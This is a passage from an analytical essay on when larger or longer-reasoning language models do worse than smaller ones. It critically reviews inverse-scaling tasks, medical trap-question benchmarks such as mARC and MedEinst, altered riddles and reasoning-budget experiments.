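Suppose a large model gives "fonder" a probability of 0.60 and "heavy" 0.02. Rescaling the two to add up to one gives "heavy" only 3%, so the model gets the item wrong. A small model that has barely learned the proverb might give "fonder" 0.010 and "heavy" 0.012, perhaps only because "heavy" has just appeared in the prompt. It would be right without having meaningfully followed the instruction. These numbers are invented, but accuracy did fall with scale in most families of models, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3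 model. The people who checked a sample of the items agreed with the answer key every time.

This result is a crossover. As in the chess experiment, a familiar answer competes with the correct one, but this task has no version without the familiar answer, such as the same instruction with a sentence nobody has heard before. The two-option format also helps weaker models, since a model that understands nothing will still get about half the items right.

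### Which trends turned upward

*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the prize tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten of the tasks, by model size in billions of parameters.

| Task | 1 | 8 | 62 | 540 | Trend, according to Wei and colleagues |
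|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a bet | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Rounding to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Logical inference | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Copying a mistake | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Ending a quotation differently | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Answering negated questions | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
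| Using a redefined symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Choosing new information | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Breaking a pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Algebra after repeated answers | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |

The eleventh task, ignoring a planted instruction, uses loss instead of accuracy, and Wei and colleagues count it as a fourth inverse trend. The label "U-shaped" is generous for some of the other tasks, because the largest model did better than the smallest on only two of the six given that label, the bets and the rounding.

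The logic task shows how a crossover can mislead. Each question gives a rule (if John has a pet, he has a dog) and a fact (he has no dog), and asks whether it follows that he has no pet. The correct answer to every question in the set is "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" scores 100% without using any logic.

Wei and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the U shape. Small models can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor task, so they guess. Middle-sized models can do the distractor task and are reliably wrong, while the largest models can tell the two tasks apart.

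The chess players went through similar stages. Class C players found neither mate, Candidate Masters found only the famous one, and Grandmasters found both. But scores never dipped as skill rose, because a player who sees neither mate can't guess the three-move one. If the experimenters had asked whether the shortest mate took three moves or five, Class C players guessing at random would have outscored the Candidate Masters, who would all have said five.

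The comparison between the Grandmasters and PaLM is weaker on how each got past the familiar answer. The Grandmasters noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. PaLM's test only compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, so the model could not search further. When Wei and colleagues let the largest model write out its reasoning after one worked example, its score on the quotations rose from 40% to 82%. The same example without the reasoning raised it to 66%.

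Later models have done better on most of the tasks. GPT-4 was near perfect on the logic and algebra tasks, though still poor on the quotations. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reran nine of the tasks on three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini). Longer reasoning mostly raised their scores or left them about the same. All three models stayed above 98% on logic, and their scores on the bets and algebra were mostly near perfect.

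Scores for models released in 2026 seem to be scarce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, still uses the 2023 curves to illustrate inverse scaling. Current models are much more capable and would probably solve most of these tasks, but that is a guess. High scores would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2023 and newer models may have trained on them.

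### More confidence in the wrong program

In Python, a single line can swap the names of two built-in functions. After `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures length and `len` prints. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put such a line before each of 1,000 functions from public code. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a version that used the swapped names correctly.

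Every model in the main test preferred the wrong version every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes and there was no crossover in accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as accuracy getting worse with scale. In three model families trained mainly on ordinary text, the loss grew with size because larger models were more confident in the wrong version. In models trained heavily on code, the loss was mostly flat.

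Larger models may have memorised some of these functions, which came from popular public projects. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the code-trained models had probably seen more such code and did not show the same rise. The extra confidence matters to someone who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to check, but not to someone who uses only its first choice.

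### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted the responses of 32 models into correct, wrong and avoidant. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reorganising information. Larger models gave more correct answers and avoided fewer questions. Among models not tuned after pre-training, larger ones also gave considerably more wrong answers.

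Suppose that out of 100 questions a small model answers 20 correctly, gets 30 wrong and avoids 50, while a large one answers 50 correctly, gets 45 wrong and avoids 5. The large model gives more right answers, but also 15 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, the small model scores 20 − 30*k* and the large one 50 − 45*k*. The small model scores higher only when *k* is above 2, meaning a mistake does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. A student using the model for practice questions would choose the large one, but a pharmacist might not, because a mistake could harm a patient.

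The football fans in the memory experiment similarly gave more correct names and more false ones. But the small models' "avoidant" responses are weak evidence of caution, because that category included any output that could not count as an answer, and the untuned models produced a lot of it.

Instruction tuning also had a large effect. The study included nine pairs of models with the same pre-training, and only one model in each pair was then trained to follow instructions. The tuned models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused this by penalising hedged answers. Volunteers who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on questions they recognised as hard. All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, so the balance between errors and refusals may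 be quite different in current models.

### Thirty-one models on ordinary questions

The prize tasks are deliberately unusual, but Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for cases where smaller models beat larger ones on ordinary test questions about school maths, reading, science and common sense. Hakim gave 1,485 problems to 31 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. Larger models did better on 48.1% of the problems. Smaller models did better on 7.7% (115 problems), by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

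Hakim argues that the larger models wrote too much and made mistakes along the way. To test this, Hakim gave seven of the models the 115 problems again and asked for short answers, such as a maths solution in under 50 words.

| Prompt | Three smaller models | Four larger models | Smaller models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
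| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

With brief answers, the larger models moved ahead by 7.7 points on the school maths and by 15.9 points on the harder science questions. Those two groups contain only 13 and 11 of the 115 problems.

The way Hakim chose the problems could explain much of this. A problem counted as a win for smaller models if their average score was more than five points higher, so Hakim chose the 115 problems after the models had been scored. The paper's text mentions 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but its list of models contains only four, along with 19 that have 10 billion or fewer. With only four larger models, one unlucky failure lowers their average by 25 points.

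If every model, regardless of size, had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, the smaller models would lead by more than five points on about a third of the problems, and their average lead on those problems would be more than 20 points. Larger models are better on most questions, so fewer such cases would arise by chance. But 7.7% is still not obviously more than chance would produce. Hakim could have checked by using half of the models to choose the problems and the other half to measure the gap.

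The brevity test has the same weakness. Hakim tried the short prompts only on problems that larger models had tended to fail and smaller ones had tended to solve. On those problems, almost any new wording should improve the larger models' results and slightly worsen the smaller ones', which is what happened. Some of the large 26-point gain may well come from brevity. To find out how much, Hakim would need to try a second new prompt that doesn't ask for short answers and get results on all 1,485 problems.

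Wordy responses may also have lost marks even when their reasoning was sound. The study cut responses off at 512 tokens and marked a response wrong if the scoring program couldn't find a final answer in it. On multiple-choice questions, the ordinary prompt had no instruction to give a letter, while the brief prompt did. Hakim checked 200 responses and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But a 1.5% error rate would still mean about 90 misread responses from the four largest models, and selecting the problems on which large models scored badly would pick up many of them.

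*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) gives a better idea of how rare crossovers are on ordinary tasks. It compares smaller and larger models from the same family on questions about images. When the larger model had at least twice as many parameters, the smaller one was clearly ahead in 3.3% of 9,768 comparisons. Between the smallest and largest members of each family, this happened in 9 of 666 comparisons, or 1.4%. Some of these cases are probably due to chance. The drop is what one would expect if crossovers become less likely as the gap in skill widens.

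### Errors that look more human

Larger models may make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes may be the kind people make. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) describes one such mistake. Suppose a hand of cards contains either an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. Many people conclude that it contains a queen, but it could hold a king, a jack and an ace. According to the erotetic (question-based) theory of reasoning, people treat the first statement as a question about which pair is in the hand, and "an ace" as the answer.

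*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on 383 problems generated from a theory that predicts human fallacies. It ranked the models by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between pairs of answers. In higher-rated models, a larger share of wrong answers matched the predicted fallacies. The correlation was 0.36, so a model's rating accounts for only about 13% of the variation in this share.

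Human-like fallacies can make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors even if it commits fewer of them. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and 18 of its errors are human-like fallacies (30%). A strong model gets 30 wrong, and 15 are human-like (50%). The share rises because other errors, such as misreading the question, fall much more steeply, from 42 to 15.

In the actual study, higher-rated models were right no more often than lower-rated ones (the correlation was 0.004), and the average score was 40.6%. Higher-rated models also did not clearly commit more fallacies as a share of all their answers. The study therefore supports only a modest finding about the mix of errors.

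The researchers also reversed the order of the statements, which often stops people from making the mistake. This corrected 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Like moving the bishop in the chess experiment, this tests whether the errors of people and models have a common cause, so it is better evidence than resemblance alone. A comparison with some other rewording would make it more convincing, since a model may correct a few errors whenever the question changes. The models may also have learned the fallacies from human writing, in which case they could make the same mistakes as people through a different process.

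### What changes along with size

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than size. The smallest PaLM model in the table above was trained on 40 billion tokens, and the other three on 780 billion. Accuracy on the logic task fell from 100% for the smallest model to zero for the next, which had eight times the parameters and nearly twenty times the training text.

McKenzie and colleagues partly separated the effects of model size and amount of training by testing Anthropic's models at 15 points during training, while the number of parameters stayed fixed. On the bets, the negated questions and the broken patterns, models of every size got worse as they trained on more text. The chess research lacks this kind of study, which follows the same learner over time. The results show that more training can itself cause the decline, at least on these tasks.

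The effects of tuning and size are harder to separate when researchers compare successive commercial models. OpenAI changed its training methods between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so GPT-4's recovery on the bets may be partly due to tuning. But in two model families, tuning meant to make models follow instructions strengthened the tendency of larger models to correct a mistake they had been told to copy.

Hakim's comparison confounds size with developer, because all four of the listed models with at least 70 billion parameters are from Meta's Llama family. Parameter count can also be a misleading measure of size. In *On the Limits of Scale*, the larger model in a crossover was often a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Crossovers still occurred when the researchers excluded these models.

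The prompt can also change the direction of a trend. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four inverse trends became flat or U-shaped. The example raised the largest model's score on the quotations by 18 points and the smallest model's by one, the opposite of expertise reversal. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead reduced the largest model's score on the quotations to 0.3%. On tasks where this instruction lowered scores, the models often wrote no reasoning.

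Comparing each model with itself avoids most of these problems. For example, researchers can give a model pairs of medical cases that differ in one decisive detail and compare its answers.

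## Trap questions that test models for fixation on familiar answers

In the chess experiment, the masters showed that they had the skill by finding the shorter mate once the famous one was gone. Researchers testing language models usually work in the opposite order. They begin with a plain question whose familiar answer is correct, then change one detail to make that answer wrong. For example, "Which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of steel?" might become "Which weighs more, two kilograms of feathers or a kilogram of steel?"

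A model that answers "they weigh the same" to both questions has probably repeated the familiar answer without accounting for the change. If it answers "the steel" to the changed question, it has made some other mistake. If it got the plain question wrong, its answer to the changed one is weak evidence about fixation.

A right answer to the plain question shows that the model knows the familiar answer, but not that it could have found the answer to the changed question. The chess experiment didn't have this problem. It hardly matters for the question about feathers and steel, but it might in medicine, because a model can know a lot about one disease and little about the disease that the changed symptoms point to.

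### Two early attempts

Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, tested language models on puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants see a "wall" of 16 words and sort them into four groups of four. The puzzle writers plant red herrings, words that seem to belong together but don't. In one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro seem to form a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst, which are all gay villages. The show's contestants solved 285 of 494 walls, while GPT-4 solved seven at most.

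To find out how much of this was due to red herrings, the researchers randomly swapped groups between walls, which broke up most of the planted overlaps. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4 then found 595 of the 1,976 groups, up from 239. The red herrings clearly did harm, but even with most of them removed, GPT-4 missed 70% of the groups, perhaps because many depend on British trivia. The researchers didn't test people on the altered walls, so the study can't show whether red herrings hurt GPT-4 more than they hurt quiz contestants.

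In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) used a test closer to Luchins's water jars. It included sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which take several steps, and sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the sevens and add 5 and 9. They showed three models six of the long sums and then tested them on six with the shortcut.

The experiment barely tests fixation, because a solver stuck on the long method still gets the right answer. The number of steps could show which method a model used, but it didn't change with the order of the sums. Correct answers took one step when the models answered directly and three when they wrote a chain of thought. The researchers call the extra steps a mental set, but a model told to reason step by step will naturally write more steps. Each condition had six sums, so one answer moves a score by 17 percentage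 points, and no people took part. Seeing the long sums first never lowered the scores of GPT-4o or the larger Llama model on the shortcut sums.

### Medical questions with an impossible obvious answer

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents the medicine abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In each question, a familiar pattern leads to a wrong option. One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old with the invented "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain and takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. In an ordinary exam question, lethargy in a patient taking these drugs would suggest bleeding in the brain. That is impossible here, so the right choice is to find out more about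 the patient's history. GPT-4o chose to give plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin, and mentioned a possible bleed inside the skull.

Five doctors took the test and averaged 66%. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, and several others did no better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Within the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families, larger models tended to do better.

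A year later, the best models had caught up with doctors. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to newer reasoning models at their highest reasoning settings. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75% over 15 runs, and the doctors averaged 66%. Neither its score nor those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the doctors' average. But with only five doctors, the margin of error on that average ran from 55% to 75%, so the study could easily have missed a modest gap in either direction.

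Only the strongest models do well on trap questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, on a large set of medical benchmarks. The models averaged 37% on mARC, a set of trap questions, and 78% on MedQA, a standard collection of exam questions.

Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 11, reliably wrong on five and inconsistent on four. The researchers take this as evidence that strong models can avoid fixation where people are most prone to it. But they chose these questions because most of the doctors had got them wrong, so the doctors were bound to look bad, much as the larger models were in Hakim's comparison. A fairer comparison would also include the doctors' results on the questions Claude missed.

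The larger problem is that mARC contains only traps. Without a plain version of each question, a wrong answer could come from fixation, missing knowledge or a reasonable objection to an odd question. In another item, a boy was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. A nurse measures a dangerously low blood pressure on the right arm. The researchers treat the reading as unreliable, and o1 went wrong by proposing to check it with a cuff on his forehead. But a cuff normally goes around the upper arm, which he still has, so a doctor could reasonably believe the reading.

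The questions and answers have also been public since 2025, and newer models may have trained on them.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one detail

*MedEinst* includes the plain versions that mARC lacks. Its 5,383 pairs of cases cover 49 diseases and come from a public dataset for automatic diagnosis. A language model rewrote each record as a patient's own account of the illness. It then found the detail that best separated the correct disease from its closest rival and replaced that detail with one typical of the rival.

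One pair of questions describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden stabbing chest pain, trouble breathing and a family history of collapsed lung. In the plain version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The changed version replaces his own collapsed lung with a past clot in a deep vein, so the correct diagnosis becomes a clot in the lung.

The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the changed case now pointed to the rival disease. Four doctors reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and passed 96.1% of them. No doctors took the test itself, so the models' results can't be compared with human ones.

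The main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = (plain case right and old diagnosis repeated in the changed case) ÷ (plain case right)

GPT-5 diagnosed the plain case correctly in 543 of every 1,000 pairs. In about 282 of those pairs, it gave the same diagnosis for the changed case, so its bias trap rate was 52% (282 ÷ 543). It got both cases right in 158 pairs. In the remaining 103, it gave the changed case a different wrong diagnosis, which isn't a sign of fixation on the old answer. The table gives the same breakdown for other models.

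| Model | Plain case right | Old diagnosis repeated | Both cases right | Another wrong diagnosis | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 543 | 282 | 158 | 103 | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 536 | 326 | 110 | 100 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 421 | 181 | 124 | 116 | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 441 | 239 | 113 | 89 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 403 | 175 | 119 | 109 | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 405 | 175 | 114 | 116 | 43.3% |
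| Lingshu-7B | 149 | 55 | 32 | 62 | 36.7% |
| Lingshu-32B | 277 | 150 | 62 | 65 | 54.2% |

### Whether scale makes fixation worse

The researchers sum up their results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They argue that larger models learn the usual patterns so well that they become overconfident in their first idea. Their figures for Qwen3 don't support this. The trap rate fell from 54.2% with 14 billion parameters to 43.5% with 32 billion, and was 43.3% with 235 billion.

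Lingshu, a family of medical models, fits the argument better, since the trap rate rose from 36.7% in the smaller model to 54.2% in the larger one. But the smaller model got only 149 plain cases right, and it gave an unrelated wrong diagnosis for the changed versions of 62 of them, so its lower trap rate is largely due to other mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can't show whether the trap rate rises with size, because their developers haven't published how large the models are.

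The table offers more support for a link with capability. Across the ten general-purpose models in the study, the correlation between accuracy on plain cases and the trap rate is about 0.76. It depends heavily on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drops to about 0.42 without them. The formula also gives models a lower trap rate when they make unrelated errors. Among answers that named one of the two diseases in the pair, GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis 64% of the time and the smaller Lingshu model 63%.

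GPT-5 also got both cases right more often than any other model working alone, so its high trap rate hurt its performance but did not produce a crossover. Gemini 2.5 Pro does show a crossover, because it easily beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain cases but got both cases right less often (110 against 124).

The trap rate can also fall while the number of trapped cases rises. The researchers built a program that makes Qwen3-32B weigh the evidence for and against each possible disease, consult medical literature and look up similar cases. The trap rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%, and the number of pairs with both cases right doubled to 242. But the program also got more plain cases right, 695 in all, so the number of pairs in which it repeated the old diagnosis rose from 175 to 235. The program was still a large improvement.

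### How familiar the plain cases were

Fixation requires a strongly familiar answer, such as the smothered mate that a chess master recognises at once, and it is not clear that *MedEinst* has one. *MedEinst* kept only records in which the dataset gave the correct disease and its closest rival probabilities less than 0.5% apart, so that a model couldn't succeed just by naming the more common disease. But this made the plain cases close calls, and even GPT-5 got 46% of them wrong.

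A solver that always narrowed the case down to the right two diseases and then tossed a coin would have a trap rate of 50%, about the same as GPT-5's, without any fixation. GPT-5 did favour the old diagnosis, choosing it in 64% of the changed cases where it named one of the two. This might be fixation, or it might be due to the rest of the case, which the researchers wrote around the old disease. In the example, the young smoker still has a family history of collapsed lungs. Going by probability alone, a doctor should change the diagnosis only if the earlier clot outweighs everything that still points to a collapsed lung. In practice, the doctor would order a scan.

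A third set, of ordinary cases of a clot in the lung, would help test for fixation. If GPT-5 also missed half of those, its failure on the changed cases would be weak evidence of fixation.

The choice of judges adds to the doubt, because GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped decide which pairs to keep and then took the test. This might have favoured them, since they could reject cases they read differently. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis in more than half of the pairs where they had got the plain case right. Perhaps recognising a correct diagnosis is easier than producing one. Or perhaps the judges agreed too readily with the diagnoses they were asked to check, in which case some of the answer key is wrong. The doctors' review is reassuring, but the doctors were also assessing diagnoses that someone else had supplied.

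### Why the two medical tests disagree

The strongest reasoning models avoided most traps on mARC, but some of the strongest fell into more than half of those on *MedEinst*. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the doctors on mARC but had the highest trap rate of any general-purpose model on *MedEinst*.

The main reason is probably that the traps differ. A patient without a brain can't have a brain bleed, so one step of logic rules out the familiar answer, and a model that writes out its reasoning has a good chance of taking that step. Nothing in the chest-pain case rules out a collapsed lung, so the model has to judge how much one detail should count against several others, and writing more doesn't necessarily improve that judgement. About half of the mARC questions also let the test-taker ask for more information, which is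 often the right answer, while *MedEinst* requires a diagnosis.

The two tests also use different measures. Shidara and colleagues report the share of trap questions that a model got right, while the trap rate is the frequency of one kind of error among pairs in which the model got only one case right. GPT-5 looks unusually prone to fixation by its trap rate, although it got both cases right more often than the other models.

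*MedEinst* offers a clue about where the errors arise, because in over 35% of the errors analysed, GPT-5's written reasoning never mentioned the changed detail. This resembles the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it, but the comparison is loose because a chain of thought is an incomplete record of the information the model used.

### Exam questions without the right answer

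A simpler way to alter a question is to remove the correct option. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, writing a chain of thought each time.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Loss in percentage points |
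|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell the least. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same on the original questions but 25 points apart on the altered ones. As on mARC, reasoning models seem less vulnerable, and the model with the lowest score on the original questions had the largest drop.

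Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" makes a question harder for anyone. With the original options, a test-taker only has to choose the best one, but to choose the replacement they have to be confident that every other option is wrong. A model that truly reasoned about medicine might therefore score lower, though Bedi and colleagues argue that it would keep the same score because the medicine hasn't changed. The study had no human test-takers to show how much harder the questions became. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase would have shown how much the phrase itself makes models less likely to choose an option.

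Such a test is hard to give to people if the right answer is always the same. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) made "None of the above" the right answer to every question, and the researchers left people out because they would soon spot the pattern. The models couldn't, since they saw each question separately. Mixing altered and unaltered questions would remove the pattern.

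*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found a substantial drop in accuracy when no option was right. The exception was Med-Phi, a medical model whose score rose on the Polish questions but not the English ones. The researchers suspect that its mainly English training interfered with the way they tested it in Polish. A model that favours the "none" option will look flexible on such a test even if it hasn't reasoned about the question.

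### Revising a judgement on new information

Medical schools have long used another test of how people change their minds, the script concordance test. The test-taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then gets new information and rates how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis or the suitability of the treatment. There is no single right answer. Usually, the most popular answer among a panel of experts earns a full mark, and other answers earn marks in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six experts chose "slightly more likely" and three chose "no change", "no change" would earn half a mark.

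*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes 750 such questions, with results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). This is by far the largest human comparison group among these tests. The models equalled or beat the students on several exams, but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published version of the study, which tested ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 63.9%, higher than the reasoning models o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek-R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%).

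The reasoning models lost marks by changing their judgement too much. They overused the most extreme answers and often treated new information as important when the experts thought it should make no difference. A solver fixated on its first idea would change its judgement too little, so an excessively strong prior can't explain all of these models' difficulties with new evidence.

Part of the problem may only be how the models use the scale. A model that says "much more likely" where a doctor would say "slightly more likely" loses marks even if both would treat the patient the same way. A low score here doesn't mean that a model is generally worse than doctors at diagnosis. Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* reports on a study in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on some common clinical reasoning tasks. But models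 do seem to struggle with uncertainty elsewhere. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that were increasingly accurate with complete information but still weak at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing.

### Riddles without a trick

The clearest crossover in these tests comes from riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is the day after Sunday.

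Nine models answered every riddle ten times. One hundred people also each answered three original and three altered riddles from the same set. Both the models and the people had to give one answer and a short explanation. The last column of the table shows how many of the original riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals completed from memory |
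|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

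Claude Opus 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 23 points on the original riddles and lost to it by 23 points on the altered ones. The models as a group also beat people on the original riddles and lost to them on the altered ones. In 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

There is also good evidence that familiarity is part of the cause. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (each standard deviation of recall multiplied the odds by 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds multiplied by 0.76). Luchins found a similar effect in people, who got worse at water-jar problems that needed one method after practice on another.

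People rarely ask "How is this possible?" about something ordinary, so looking for a trick could be sensible. Fascendini and colleagues accept that it may be a reasonable guess, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the riddle needs a trick. The human results support them, since people read the same misleading wording and answered four out of five altered riddles correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still got 86% of the altered ones right, so knowing a riddle well doesn't make the mistake inevitable. Reasoning before answering may have helped it. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used extended reasoning, but they left most settings at their defaults, and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* says that Gemini 3 models reason by default. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, got only 47% right, so if it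 also reasoned before answering, reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

The idea for the study came from a similar test with pictures. In 2024 Tomer Ullman showed models images that looked like famous optical illusions but contained no illusion. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines appear to differ in length. Ullman drew lines of different lengths, and models still reported an illusion. Fascendini and colleagues mention no human scores for that test.

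The study's human results don't show how expertise affects people, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The models had seen many of these riddles in training, while the remaining participants were new to them. People who know the originals by heart would be a closer parallel to the chess masters, and they might well fall back on the familiar solution and answer that the horse is called Sunday.

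## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

Reasoning before answering may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well on the altered riddles, but it also differs from the other models in many other ways. A cleaner test is to give one model the same questions several times and change only how long it reasons. The weights stay the same, so any change in score must come from the reasoning, the instruction that produced it, or chance.

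In this research, "overthinking" can mean either wasting computation on a question the model would have answered correctly anyway or reasoning for so long that a right answer turns into a wrong one. Only the second resembles the golfer who misses a putt after thinking about the stroke. "Underthinking" means stopping before the model has done the work a question needs.

### Setting a budget and ranking answers by length

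*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* used two designs. In one, the researchers gave Claude models and models with public weights a reasoning budget of 0 to 16,384 tokens. The prompt included phrases such as "think harder" and an instruction to use every token. OpenAI's models have low, medium and high settings instead, and their reasoning can't be turned off. The models followed their budgets only loosely, but on average they wrote more when the budget was larger.

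In the other design, the prompt didn't mention length. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers from shortest to longest. They then compared accuracy across the five ranks. Each rank has one answer to every question, so hard questions are no more common among the long answers than the short ones.

Ranking answers by length can still mislead, because a model will probably write more when it gets confused. Suppose a model goes off track in 30% of its attempts and then writes three times as much as usual. The extra reasoning corrects half of these attempts, and every attempt that stays on track is right. The longest of five answers will be an off-track one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>), so the longest answers will be right only 58% of the time, while the shortest will almost always be right. Accuracy seems to fall by about 40 points as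 the reasoning gets longer, even though the extra reasoning only corrected mistakes.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 6,023 answers from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wrong answers contained twice as many hesitation words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", as right ones. Making these words very unlikely shortened the answers by about 1,000 tokens but barely changed the model's accuracy on maths problems, which suggests that the hesitation wasn't causing the errors. Hesitation can lead to more hesitation, though. When the researchers inserted a single "wait" into answers that had none, another "wait" became about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens.

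A budget avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the length before the model starts. But the instruction can itself change how the model works. A model that has to use thousands of tokens on a trivial question may look for complications. The researchers therefore also tried telling the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget.

### Counting an apple and an orange

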